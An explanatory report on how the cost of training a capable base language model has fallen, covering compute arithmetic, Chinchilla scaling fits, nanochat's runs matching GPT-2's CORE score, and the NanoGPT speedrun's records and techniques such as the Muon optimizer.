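# The falling cost of training a capable base model from scratch on open data and code

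## What does the cost of training a base model consist of?

A base model is a language model at the end of pretraining, the long computation that turns random numbers into a program that can continue almost any text. Chat assistants begin as base models, which developers then tune to follow instructions and hold a conversation. Until a few years ago, only a few organisations could afford pretraining at a useful scale. Researchers have since published web-sized collections of text and the programs needed to train on them, so anyone who can rent enough graphics processors (GPUs) can build a base model without access to anyone else's. The cost of doing so, and how fast it falls, affect how long a company can keep a capability scarce by not releasing a model, which matters for AI governance.

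A model consists of its parameters, also called weights, which are adjustable numbers. A small model has a billion or so, and OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) has 175 billion. During pretraining, software splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words and average about three quarters of an English word. The model takes in a sequence of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The software then slightly adjusts each parameter in the direction that would have made the actual next token more probable, and repeats this over billions or trillions of tokens. The resulting model can do more than autocomplete because almost any text task can be phrased as a passage whose natural continuation is the answer, as Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues point out in *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024).

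Researchers track progress by the loss, the average prediction error. For each token, they take the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. The loss is the mean of these values, so lower is better. A loss of 2.08 means that the model typically gave the correct token a probability of about one in eight. People usually quote the validation loss, which is the loss on text kept out of training.

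Pretraining accounts for most of the cost. *EngGPT2* (2026), the technical report on the model of that name, reports that the whole project took about 250,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one processor used for one hour) and €500,000. An intermediate stage took roughly 12,000 of those hours and the final tuning about 4,000, which leaves about 94% for pretraining, including a phase on longer passages. At a smaller scale, HarleyCooper (2025), in *nanochat*, documents a run of Andrej Karpathy's open program of the same name, which took hours of pretraining and then about fifteen minutes of tuning. An optional round of reinforcement learning adds an hour and a half, so the split will differ for developers who use that method heavily. Developers who already have a base model's weights avoid nearly all of the pretraining cost.

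### From parameters to dollars

Three lines of arithmetic give the price of a training run:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

GPU-hours = compute ÷ (rated speed × utilisation × 3,600)

dollars = GPU-hours × rental rate

Compute is measured in FLOP, and one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter for each token. When the model makes its prediction, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameter then takes about twice as much work, or four more operations. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, uses the same count to get 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP for 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens.

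The rule leaves out some operations, mainly part of the computation for attention, the mechanism that lets a model relate each token to earlier ones, but this makes little difference. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, counted the operations layer by layer for six models between 73 million and 6.8 billion parameters and got totals between 0.99 and 1.10 times the rule's estimate. The rule does need adjusting for models that activate only a fraction of their parameters for any given token. For those, only the active parameters are counted, as in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

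A cost estimate can be off by a factor of two if it uses the wrong rated speed for the chip. NVIDIA's datasheet for its H100 chip lists 1,979 trillion operations a second at the 16-bit precision common in pretraining, but a footnote marks this as the speed "with sparsity", a mode in which the chip skips multiplications by zero. Ordinary pretraining has no such zeros to skip, and the speed without sparsity is half as high, about 989 trillion, according to Tübingen ML Cloud's *H100* page.

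No training run reaches even that, because chips wait for data from memory and from one another. Utilisation is the share of the rated speed that a run achieves. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends aiming for more than 40%, and *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) reports 39–42% on small models, the larger of which has 3 billion parameters.

Training a model of one billion parameters on 20 billion tokens takes 6 × 10⁹ × 2 × 10¹⁰, or 1.2 × 10²⁰, FLOP. An H100 running at 40% of 989 trillion operations per second performs about 1.42 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour, so the run needs about 84 GPU-hours. At $3 per GPU-hour, the rate in HarleyCooper's budget ($24 an hour for a machine with eight H100s), the run costs about $253.

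The 40% utilisation is the least certain number in that calculation. Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) estimate in *DataComp-LM* that training a model of 1.4 billion parameters on 28.8 billion tokens takes 240 H100-hours, which implies 28% utilisation. Their figures for a model of 6.9 billion parameters imply about 43%. Larger projects don't always achieve higher utilisation. *EngGPT2* reports 21% of peak speed in pretraining. *Beam Model Technical Report* gives 21% in steady running on a newer chip, and 18% when the average includes the slow periods after restarts. At 21%, the example run costs $481.

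The same arithmetic reveals mistakes in published figures. HarleyCooper's page lists 48% utilisation and a projected 10.5 hours of pretraining on eight H100s. At 48% utilisation, the compute listed there (about 3.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP) would take under three hours. Either the utilisation or the time is off by a factor of nearly four, and the projected price of about $250 depends on which one is wrong.

Rental rates vary by provider and over time. The formula covers only the final run, not the experiments, failed attempts and salaries behind it.

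### Splitting the compute between size and text

By the formula, training a model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens costs the same as training one with 4 billion parameters on 5 billion tokens, but the resulting models are not equally good. Compute-optimal training means choosing the split between parameters and tokens that gives the lowest loss for the money.

Hoffmann and colleagues, then at DeepMind, trained over 400 models to find that split and fitted this equation to the results:

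$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the lowest loss any model can reach, because the text itself is partly unpredictable. The term with N is the extra loss from using too small a model, and the term with D is the extra loss from training on too few tokens. With a fixed budget, reducing one of these terms increases the other.

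*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed the data from the original paper's plots and found that the published constants (E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34, β = 0.28) fit it badly. They imply an optimum of about 70 tokens per parameter, but the original team's other two methods gave about 20, the ratio it used for the model it then trained. The fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding the constants for print made the fit worse. The refit gives E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658, which put the optimum at about 20.

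Putting three ways of spending 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP into the refitted equation shows the trade-off:

| Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Size penalty | Text penalty | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 billion | 80 billion | 320 | 0.58 | 0.21 | 2.61 |
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 20 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 2.53 |
| 4 billion | 5 billion | 1.25 | 0.22 | 0.59 | 2.63 |

To close a gap of 0.1 in loss while staying at 1.25 tokens per parameter, a developer would need about twice the compute.

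The large models of 2020 and 2021 had roughly the lopsided proportions of that bottom row. GPT-3 was trained on 1.7 tokens per parameter, and DeepMind's Gopher, with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, on 1.1. Developers were following Kaplan and colleagues, who advised in 2020 that a developer with ten times the compute should use 5.5 times the parameters and only 1.8 times the text. Hoffmann and colleagues attribute their disagreement with this advice partly to how the earlier team measured loss. That team gave every model the same planned training length and read off losses partway through, which overstates the loss that a run planned for the shorter length would reach.

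They tested their rule by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using about as much compute as Gopher. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam-style multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, where Gopher scored 60.0% and GPT-3 43.9%. They acknowledge that this is only one comparison at large scale, but the rule of 20 tokens per parameter has held up. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) noticed that the parameter counts behind the original analysis were ambiguous by up to 15.2%. They reran the fit under each interpretation and got about 20 every time.

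If the number of training tokens is always 20 times the number of parameters, compute is 120 times the square of the parameter count. A model with ten times the parameters therefore costs a hundred times as much to train, which would raise the cost of the $253 run to about $25,000.

Many developers depart from the rule on purpose. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that 20 tokens per parameter is optimal only for the loss at a fixed training budget. A company that expects to serve a model to millions of users may prefer to train a small model, which is cheap to run, on far more tokens than that. *Gamayun's Path to Multilingual Mastery* (2025), the report on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, lists Meta's Llama 3.2 1B at 9 trillion tokens and 6.7 × 10²² FLOP. That is about 560 times the compute of the example run, though both models have roughly a billion parameters. At the same speed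 and rental rate, it would cost about $141,000.

### What a newcomer can download

Public datasets now provide text on this scale. FineWeb, which Penedo and colleagues at the company Hugging Face released under a permissive licence, holds 15 trillion tokens drawn from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. By the rule of 20, that is enough for a model of more than 500 billion parameters. Li and colleagues published a raw pool of 240 trillion tokens and a filtered set of 3.8 trillion, along with open training code, fixed settings for five scales of training run (four model sizes, the largest at two lengths of training) and a suite of 53 tests. Filtering matters as much as volume. Penedo and colleagues trained over 70 models, using an estimated 80,000 H100-hours, to learn which pages to discard. At $3 an hour, that is about $240,000 of experiments that a newcomer doesn't have to repeat.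 When Li and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models on 280 billion tokens each, MMLU scores ranged from 35% to 44% depending on the filter.

### What "matching" a model can mean

A model said to match GPT-2 or GPT-3 may have the same architecture, meaning the same number and arrangement of parameters, or it may reach the same loss or earn the same test scores. The cost of training it depends on which kind of match is meant.

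Copying a model's architecture does not guarantee similar performance. The Gamayun report compares base models of between 1 and 1.7 billion parameters, and their MMLU scores range from 23.0% for Google's Gemma 3 1B, about chance, to 60.0% for Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 1.5B. These models differ in design as well as training, so a cleaner comparison is between two versions of Gamayun of the same size, trained on the same number of tokens. The score rose from 29.0% to 43.9% after the developers mixed instructions into the pretraining text.

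Matching the loss is a better-defined target, and it lets the builder change the model's size. Venigalla and Li took this approach in *Mosaic LLMs*, written in 2022 for MosaicML, a company that sold training services. Using a scaling equation, they predicted that a model with 30 billion parameters trained on 610 billion tokens should reach a loss of 2.071, against 2.078 for GPT-3's original recipe, with 65% less compute. They had not finished training the model. The refitted equation of Besiroglu and colleagues gives 2.03 for the smaller model and 2.01 for GPT-3, which reverses the order but keeps the two close. Losses are also comparable only on the same text split into tokens in the same way, which rules out many comparisons with older models whose training data never became public.

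Most people judge how capable a model is by its test scores. A common measure for small models is the CORE score of Li and colleagues, an average over 22 tests, rescaled so that 0 is random guessing and 1 is perfect. HarleyCooper's nanochat run scored 0.22, between the two largest versions of GPT-2 (0.21 and 0.26), with about a third of the parameters of the largest. An average can hide weak results on individual tests. Chinchilla beat Gopher comfortably on MMLU as a whole but did worse on college mathematics, 32% to 37%.

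"The cost of GPT-3" is undefined until someone picks one of these targets. Repeating the original recipe takes 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP, while the MosaicML recipe for the same predicted loss takes 1.1 × 10²³, which cuts the cost by almost two thirds with the same chip, utilisation and rental rate. If the target is a test score, the cost also depends on the training text, and a better filter can lower it by changing only the number of tokens in the formula.

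## What does it cost to match GPT-2 today?

GPT-2 is a convenient model to match because OpenAI published its weights, so anyone can run the same tests on it and a new model. OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019. The largest version has about 1.5 billion parameters and probably cost about $43,000 to train. By March 2026, training a model with a similar average score on 22 tests cost about $40.

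The $43,000 is a later reconstruction by Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who went on to direct AI at Tesla. He also wrote llm.c and nanochat, the two programs behind the reproductions described below. His estimate, as Willison (2026) quotes it, assumes that OpenAI used 32 of Google's TPU v3 devices (256 processor cores) for a week, at $8 per device-hour:

32 × 168 hours × $8 = $43,008

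In nanochat's *Beating GPT-2 for &lt;&lt;$100*, Karpathy cites a 2019 Reddit thread and a Hugging Face model description page for these inputs. Neither source is a record of what OpenAI paid. If OpenAI had a 50% discount, or if the run took half a week, the true cost was half as much. The 2019 cost would still be more than 500 times the 2026 cost.

### The $672 run

In July 2024 Karpathy trained a model with GPT-2's full 1.5-billion-parameter design using llm.c, his C and CUDA training code. The run took 24 hours on one eight-H100 machine at $28 an hour, for a total of $672 (Tom's Hardware, *Former Tesla AI Director reproduces GPT-2 in 24 hours for only $672*). At 40% utilisation, those 192 GPU-hours would supply about 2.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP, enough to train a model of this size on roughly 29 billion tokens. That is 19 tokens per parameter, so the run was probably close to the Chinchilla ratio of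 20.

The $672 run certainly reproduced GPT-2's architecture, but there was less evidence that the model matched GPT-2's abilities. Karpathy warned that he hadn't fully tuned llm.c and that his evaluations weren't comprehensive, according to Best of AI's *Let's reproduce GPT-2 (1.6B)* (2024), which summarises his post.

### nanochat and the $73 run

Karpathy released nanochat in October 2025. It covers every stage from raw text to a chat window, and he designed it to run on a single rented machine with eight H100s. Willison noted on the day of the release that about 12 hours of training gave a model slightly better than GPT-2. At $24 an hour for the machine, that is about $288.

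The project then settled on the target of beating GPT-2's CORE score of 0.2565. If each of CORE's 22 tests had four options per question, that score would correspond to about 44% correct answers, against 25% for guessing. Because the target is a score, nanochat's builders could change nearly everything about GPT-2's design.

The model that set the first official record, on 29 January 2026, has 24 layers. About 730 million of its parameters are ordinary weights used in matrix multiplications, half as many as in GPT-2. Most of the rest are "value embeddings", tables that store a list of numbers for each token. The model looks up these numbers and adds them to the attention computation at every other layer. Wang (2026), who went through the code, points out that the tables add no arithmetic to training, although they make up a large part of the model.

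Attention also takes less compute. Three of every four layers look back only 1,024 tokens, and the fourth looks back 2,048. Karpathy replaced the standard rule for updating the weight matrices with a newer one called Muon. The training text came from FineWeb-Edu, an educational subset of FineWeb. He took most of the changes to the model and the training method from a public speed contest for training a much smaller model of 124 million parameters.

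The run's log shows 16,704 training steps of 524,288 tokens each, or about 8.8 billion tokens in total. The rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per token gives 3.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, and the log records 4.33 × 10¹⁹. Attention, which the rule partly leaves out, probably explains the difference. The training steps took 3.04 hours, which implies 50% utilisation, higher than most of the larger projects achieve. At $24 an hour, the run cost $73.

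Karpathy's later run used the same H100 chip as his earlier llm.c run, so none of the drop from 192 GPU-hours to 24 came from better hardware. Some of it came from the change of target, since the llm.c run had to train a model with GPT-2's dimensions and the later run only had to match GPT-2's score.

### The leaderboard since January

nanochat keeps a public list of the fastest runs to beat GPT-2's score on eight H100s. The clock covers the training steps alone and leaves out evaluation and logging. Karpathy also turns down changes that make the code ugly or that help at only one model size. The first five entries and their settings are in nanochat's *Leaderboard*.

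| Date (2026) | Hours | GPU-hours | Cost at $24 an hour | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 January | 3.04 | 24.3 | $73 | First record, 24 layers |
| 2 February | 2.91 | 23.3 | $70 | Arithmetic with 8-bit numbers |
| 5 February | 2.76 | 22.1 | $66 | Twice as much text per training step |
| 3 March | 2.02 | 16.2 | $48 | New training text, NVIDIA's ClimbMix |
| 9 March | 1.80 | 14.4 | $43 | Adjustments found by AI agents |
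| 14 March | 1.65 | 13.2 | $40 | More adjustments found by AI agents |

The 8-bit numbers make each training step slightly less accurate, but the speedup more than makes up for it. They require a recent chip, so this saving isn't available on older GPUs.

More than half of the time saved between January and mid-March came from changing the training text. Karpathy had tried replacing FineWeb-Edu with FineWeb, the DataComp-LM text of Li and colleagues, and the Olmo dataset, but each made the results worse. Switching to ClimbMix, which a contributor had suggested, cut the time by 27%. The next record came from AI agents that searched for improvements on a 12-layer model. About 20 of their changes carried over to a larger model and made its training 11% faster (Fortune, 2026).

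The entry for 14 March appears in RepoPilot's *karpathy/nanochat* (2026), a machine-written summary of the project dated 21 June. *NanoChat Training Summary and Status* (lzwjava, 2026), a set of AI-generated notes, also gives 1.65 hours as the record that month. Both sources are weak, but they agree, and neither mentions a faster time. In June the AI developer Recursive claimed an improvement on "NanoChat Autoresearch" in *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research*, but that test measures the lowest loss reached with a small, fixed amount of compute and is unrelated to GPT-2's score.

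People often attach the wrong price to the newest record. For example, RepoPilot's summary gives the cost of GPT-2 capability as about $48 and lists 1.65 hours as the best time, but the $48 figure is for the two-hour run of early March. At the same rental rate, 1.65 hours costs $39.60.

### Fewer tokens per parameter

nanochat also departs from the Chinchilla rule of 20 tokens per parameter. On 7 January 2026 Karpathy published a "miniseries" of models with 10 to 20 layers, which he had trained for about $100 in total. In the experiments behind it he fixed a compute budget, trained models of several sizes with it and noted which size reached the lowest loss. He then repeated this at other budgets. According to Blockchain.News' *Nanochat Miniseries v1* (2026), he found that the best number of parameters and the best number of tokens both grow with roughly the square root of compute. If both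 grow at the same rate, their ratio stays the same at every budget, which agrees with Hoffmann and colleagues. But his ratio was 8, not 20.

The project's default ratio has since moved from 8 to 10.5. Wang says the new number came from a sweep over a grid of four compute budgets and six model depths. The program also now counts only the output layer and the weights that do multiplications, and ignores the lookup tables. Counting fewer parameters raises the ratio by itself, so the new counting method may explain some of the increase.

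The way nanochat counts parameters can't explain why it uses fewer training tokens per parameter than Chinchilla, though. Including the lookup tables would widen the gap, because a 24-layer nanochat model has about 1.38 billion parameters in all, which lowers its ratio from 10.5 tokens per parameter to 5.6. Differences in design are a more plausible cause. nanochat's documentation mentions the short attention windows and the value embeddings, and the training text and Muon optimizer also differ from what DeepMind used. The documentation also lists the greater benefit smaller models get from more data per parameter, but that can't be the cause because it would push nanochat's ratio above 20.

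For a given budget, moving from 20 to 10.5 tokens per parameter means about 38% more parameters and 28% fewer tokens. In the refitted equation of Besiroglu and colleagues, this changes the predicted loss by less than 0.01 at the 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP of the earlier example. The curve is so flat near its lowest point that two careful teams could easily settle on different ratios, and neither would waste much money by using the other's.

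The record runs also depart from the optimum of 10.5 tokens per parameter. In early 2026, GPT-2's score fell between the scores of 24-layer and 26-layer models, and a 25-layer model is awkward to build because its dimensions don't divide evenly. Karpathy therefore trained a 24-layer model for longer than the optimum in January (12 tokens per parameter) and a 26-layer model for less in February (8.5, then 8.25). The 24-layer model needed only 9.5 with ClimbMix, and 8.7 after the agents' changes. It then matched GPT-2's score with about 6.4 billion tokens, down from 8.8 billion in January.

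### How good is the match?

Small differences in CORE scores are mostly due to chance. Karpathy ran the two-hour recipe of 3 March seven times with identical settings, and the scores ranged from 0.2512 to 0.2677. That spread is about a third of the gap between the two largest versions of GPT-2. Three of the seven runs fell short of GPT-2, so a single $48 attempt had a little better than an even chance of beating it.

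The seven runs averaged 0.2571, which is 0.0006 above the target. Individual runs had a standard deviation of about 0.005, so the average is uncertain by about 0.002. On this evidence, the $48 model is as good as GPT-2 but not demonstrably better. The three earlier records each rest on one published run, and their margins of 0.001 to 0.004 could be due to chance.

The evidence of beating GPT-2 is much stronger for the 1.80-hour record. Five identical runs averaged 0.2690, which is 0.0125 above GPT-2 and too big a margin for chance to explain. Karpathy could have shortened the $43 run and still passed GPT-2, but he also wanted to keep the validation loss, which he regards as the steadier measure, below that of the previous record. It was only slightly lower, at 0.71808 bits per byte of text against 0.71854.

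Loss would be a good second check, but the leaderboard gives none for the 2019 GPT-2, so the claim of a match rests on CORE alone. nanochat could be ahead on CORE's 22 tests and behind on something else. Its contributors chose its text and settings over several months with the CORE score in view, while OpenAI trained GPT-2 years before the benchmark existed. That advantage is hard to measure. The March models lead by enough that they are unlikely to be much worse than GPT-2 overall, but a test that nobody had tuned for would be better evidence than another run of CORE.

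GPT-2 is also weak by current standards. nanochat's front page compares a conversation with the finished model to "talking to a kindergartener". *nanochat-d24* (2026) reports results for a third-party version of the March code, trained on a single consumer graphics card. The base model scored 23.6% on MMLU, about what guessing gives, and solved none of the grade-school maths problems in GSM8K. Tuning the model for chat raised these scores to 35.3% and 10.2%, and reinforcement learning on maths problems then raised the GSM8K score to 16.5%.

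Part of the jump probably comes from the format of the test questions. On a set of easy science questions, the same model went from 24% to 53% after chat tuning, which was too short to be likely to teach it much science. More likely, the base model had already learned some of the answers but couldn't answer in the test's format. This version also had a higher loss than Karpathy's runs (0.830 against 0.718), so it may understate what the official model can do. Even so, a model that fails five in six grade-school maths problems after tuning is no use for most of the work people now give to AI systems.

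### What the buyer actually pays

All the dollar figures in the table assume on-demand rental. Cloud companies also rent out idle machines at lower "spot" prices, but can take them back at short notice. nanochat's documentation puts a three-hour run at about $72 on demand and about $20 on spot. RepoPilot's summary gives about $15 on spot for the two-hour run. At those rates, the 1.65-hour run would cost $11 or $12. A training run that saves its progress can resume after losing its machine, so spot prices are realistic for a run this short.

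GPU-hours are a better basis for comparison over time because they don't change with rental prices. In July 2024 Karpathy paid $28 an hour for the kind of machine he priced at $24 an hour in 2026, so the llm.c run would have cost $576 at the later rate.

An outsider will also pay more than the record figure, because that figure covers only the training steps. One full reproduction, *nanochat-jax*, is a rewrite for Google's TPU chips by the GitHub user tucan9389. It cost $60.80 at spot prices, from building the tokeniser to tuning for chat. The base model scored 0.2695 on CORE, almost exactly the average of Karpathy's March runs. This is the best evidence that the result doesn't depend on one person's setup, since the chips and much of the code were different.

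A model trained on cheap hardware may not match GPT-2. *nanochat d24 base champion*, a 24-layer model with 911 million parameters, was trained for about 465 hours (19 days) on one NVIDIA RTX 4070, a home graphics card with 12 gigabytes of memory. The training target was 32 tokens per parameter, three times nanochat's optimum. The model scored 0.1514, well short of GPT-2's score.

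## How did a public speed contest cut a small training run from 45 minutes to under 90 seconds?

Karpathy took many of the ideas in nanochat from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The contest's baseline, from May 2024, took 45 minutes on a machine with eight H100s. By June 2026 the fastest reported run took 77.5 seconds. At the $24 an hour that Karpathy uses to price his own runs, the cost of one run fell from $18 to about 52 cents. The contest used the same type of chip the whole time, so better methods and software account for almost all of the gain.

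### The rules

Keller Jordan, a machine-learning researcher, runs the contest. Contestants train a model from random weights on eight H100s until its validation loss on FineWeb reaches 3.28, at which point it typically gives the correct token a probability of about one in 27. The target comes from Karpathy's reproduction of the smallest GPT-2 with llm.c. That model has 124 million parameters, a twelfth as many as the GPT-2 that nanochat matches.

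Under the rules in Ecosyste.ms' *Modded-NanoGPT*, a February 2025 copy of the contest's documentation, contestants may change the model's design, the training method and the software, but must use the same stream of FineWeb tokens. Because losses vary a little from run to run, they must also submit enough runs to show that their average loss is at or below 3.28, with less than a 1% probability that luck explains the result. An early version of the rules, preserved in Ecosyste.ms' *Modded-NanoGPT-RWKV*, also limited models to 124 million active parameters per token.

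The contest fixes the training text, so contestants can't switch to a better dataset, the change that helped nanochat most. They also can't change how the text is split into tokens. A January 2025 run finished in 2.77 minutes, when the official record was 2.99, but it didn't count because its tokeniser had a vocabulary nearly half the usual size.

The clock covers only training. In early 2025, compiling the program for the first time took around five minutes, longer than the timed run. One compiler setting saved about three seconds of training but added 25 minutes of untimed compilation, and Jordan banned it after the 21st record.

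### Two years of records

The table's dates and times up to May 2025 come from Ecosyste.ms and a later copy of the same documentation, Trendshift's *Modded-NanoGPT*. The March 2026 time comes from METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do.

| Date | Time | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 28 May 2024 | 45 min | Karpathy's llm.c baseline |
| 6 June 2024 | 31.4 min | Rotary position encoding, tuned learning rate |
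| 4 October 2024 | 24.9 min | Muon optimizer |
| 14 October 2024 | 15.2 min | Query-key normalisation and other design changes |
| 6 November 2024 | 8.2 min | Skip connections |
| 19 November 2024 | 5.03 min | New attention software |
| 4 December 2024 | 4.41 min | Value embeddings |
| 16 January 2025 | 2.99 min | Long and short attention windows, faster Muon |
| 25 May 2025 | 2.98 min | Computing and communicating at the same time |
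| March 2026 | 1.43 min | Dozens of small changes since May 2025 |
| May 2026 | 1.35 min | A correction to the output of attention |
| June 2026 | 1.29 min | Changes found by Recursive's automated system |

Training time fell 15-fold in the first eight months, then took another fourteen months to halve. Most of the early gain came from training on less text. The baseline run used 10 billion tokens, about 81 per parameter, which is four times the Chinchilla ratio. By early 2025 the record run used 0.73 billion, or about 6 per parameter. Because the number of tokens fell almost 14-fold while the time fell 15-fold, the machine was processing only about 10% more tokens per second than at the start. Contestants made the software much faster, but their new methods also added work to each token, which probably offset most of that speedup.

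The two newest times are less certain than the rest. *modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026) describes how three Yale students cut the record from 81.8 to 81.2 seconds in May. The code they started from took 85.9 seconds on a machine rented from a different provider, a 4-second difference that is almost seven times their improvement. Recursive announced 77.5 seconds on 11 June, against a previous best of 79.7, and a post by Yiping Wang (2026) on the same day gives 77.34. Both figures come from announcements, not the contest's own table of records.

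### Muon

During training, the software works out a gradient for every parameter, which measures how the loss would change if that parameter moved slightly. An optimizer is the rule for turning gradients into updates. The usual choice, Adam, treats each parameter separately and divides its step by the typical size of its recent gradients. Muon treats the weights of a layer as a single matrix W and updates them together:

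$$M \leftarrow \beta M + G, \qquad O \approx UV^{\top} \text{ where } M = USV^{\top}, \qquad W \leftarrow W - \eta\, O$$

G is the matrix of gradients. M is a running sum of gradients in which older ones count for less, because β is slightly below 1. The learning rate η sets the size of the step. The contest's code uses Nesterov momentum, a variant that gives the newest gradient a little extra weight.

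The middle part is what distinguishes Muon. Any matrix stretches its input by different amounts in different directions, and these amounts are its singular values, the entries of S. U and V only rotate or reflect. Replacing M with UVᵀ keeps the directions and sets every singular value to 1. As an example, take

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 4 \\ 4 & 5 \end{pmatrix}$$

This matrix multiplies the direction (1, 1) by 9 and the direction (1, −1) by 1. If the update were proportional to M, it would change the layer nine times as much in the first direction as in the second. For this matrix, UVᵀ is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so Muon changes the layer equally in both directions. This may help because a few strong directions dominate the gradients of language models, but the weak directions also contain useful information.

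Computing U, S and V exactly at every step would be far too slow, so Muon approximates the result with a few matrix multiplications, a method called Newton–Schulz iteration. The program first divides M by its overall size, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. In the example this is √82, or about 9.06. It then repeats the following step five times:

$$X \leftarrow 3.4445\,X - 4.7750\,(XX^{\top})X + 2.0315\,(XX^{\top})^2X$$

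The step changes each singular value s to 3.4445s − 4.7750s³ + 2.0315s⁵ and leaves the directions alone. The two singular values in the example change like this:

| | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong direction | 0.994 | 0.706 | 1.108 | 0.714 | 1.098 | 0.703 |
| Weak direction | 0.110 | 0.374 | 1.053 | 0.682 | 1.134 | 0.753 |

The ratio between them falls from nine to about one, and the final matrix is

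$$X \approx \begin{pmatrix} 0.728 & -0.025 \\ -0.025 & 0.728 \end{pmatrix}$$

The values never settle at 1 because Jordan and his collaborators chose coefficients that make small singular values grow as fast as possible, by a factor of up to 3.44 per step, to keep the number of steps low. They found that it makes little difference if the values end up anywhere between about 0.68 and 1.13. *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, from Prime Intellect, a company that rents out computing power and trains models, describes a later experiment that supports this finding. An AI agent running on the model Kimi K3 found coefficients that brought the values to between 0.98 and 1.00, but the loss after training was 0.002 worse.

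Jordan's documentation credits the use of Newton–Schulz iteration to a 2024 draft by Jeremy Bernstein and Laker Newhouse. It also says that Muon needs about two-thirds as many tokens as Adam and adds under 2% to the running time. The first version of Muon cut the record time by 21%. Two weeks later, contestants cut the record from 15.2 to 13.1 minutes by dividing Muon's extra computation among the eight GPUs.

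### Changes to the model's design

Several of the other changes concern attention. In each attention layer, every token gets three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. The model scores how well a token's query matches the keys of the tokens before it, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and uses those weights to average the values.

GPT-2 learned a separate list of numbers for each position in the text and added it to the token at that position. Rotary position encoding instead rotates pairs of numbers within each query and key by an angle proportional to the token's position. When the model compares a query at position m with a key at position n, only the difference between the two angles matters, and that depends on m − n. A pattern such as "look at the previous word" therefore works the same way anywhere in the text. Rotary encoding was introduced at the same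 time as a better learning rate. Together they cut the time by 30%, but the record table doesn't show how much each contributed.

Query-key normalisation rescales all queries and keys to a fixed length before the model compares them. Without it, they can grow during training until one token gets nearly all the attention weight, which makes training unstable at high learning rates. This change was part of the largest single cut in the contest's history, from 22.3 to 15.2 minutes. The same record also started each layer's final weights at zero, so that the layer adds nothing until training changes them, and squared the output of ReLU, the function that replaces negative numbers with zero.

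A standard model passes information from each layer to the next. Contestants added shortcuts, called skip connections, from the input to every layer and from early layers to late ones. The early-to-late connections copy the U-net, a design from image processing. Value embeddings, the lookup tables that nanochat later adopted, first appeared in the contest in December 2024 and cut the time from 4.66 to 4.41 minutes. Contestants can add these tables despite a limit on active parameters, because the model uses only a few rows of a table for each token.

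### Shorter windows, smaller numbers and better schedules

Comparing every token with all earlier tokens takes a lot of computation, because the number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length. In November 2024 a contestant switched to FlexAttention, then a new feature of the programming library PyTorch, which skips comparisons outside a chosen pattern. That cut the training time from 7.2 to 5.03 minutes. Contestants then limited comparisons to a short window of recent tokens early in training and lengthened the window as training went on. Later they gave some layers long windows and others short ones.

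Low-precision arithmetic speeds up training because chips calculate faster with numbers that have fewer digits. Doing more of the calculation in 16-bit numbers cut the record from 8.2 to 7.8 minutes. In January 2025, using 8-bit numbers in the output layer, along with two smaller changes, cut it from 3.4 to 3.14 minutes.

Contestants also gained time by changing the batch size, which is the amount of text the model processes before each update. Smaller batches allow more updates for the same text. Contestants first reduced the batch size and later made it grow during training. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, a post on the forum LessWrong about the records of July to October 2025, estimates that varying the batch size saved 4 seconds and starting training sequences at the beginning of documents saved 3. The post's rough estimates add up to about 19 seconds from changes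 to the model and its training and 9 from engineering.

Little slack remains in recent records. The Yale students found that cutting the run from 1,440 scheduled steps to 1,410 saved 1.64 seconds but left the loss at 3.2832, just too high. They fixed this with a small change to attention. Part of a layer's output repeats what the token's own value already contributed, so their code subtracts some of that repetition, and the model learns how much to subtract in each of 36 places. The subtraction added about 1.1 seconds and lowered the loss to 3.2787, so the record improved by about half a second.

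### Where the 31-fold gain came from

In April 2026 METR published a classification of 77 records, set by 36 contributors, that together cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43, a factor of 31. A METR researcher reviewed the code for each record with help from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, then rated how non-obvious the idea was and identified where it came from.

| Origin | Combined speed-up | Example |
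|---|---|---|
| Imported from a paper or library | 6.7 times | A faster attention library |
| Adapted from existing work | 3.0 times | U-net skip connections |
| Invented during the contest | 1.6 times | Muon |

The rounded factors multiply to roughly 31. On a logarithmic scale, imported ideas account for a little over half of the gain, adapted ones for about a third and invented ones for about a seventh. Muon's first record sped up training by a factor of 1.26. If METR's total is right, all the other invented ideas together added a factor of only about 1.3.

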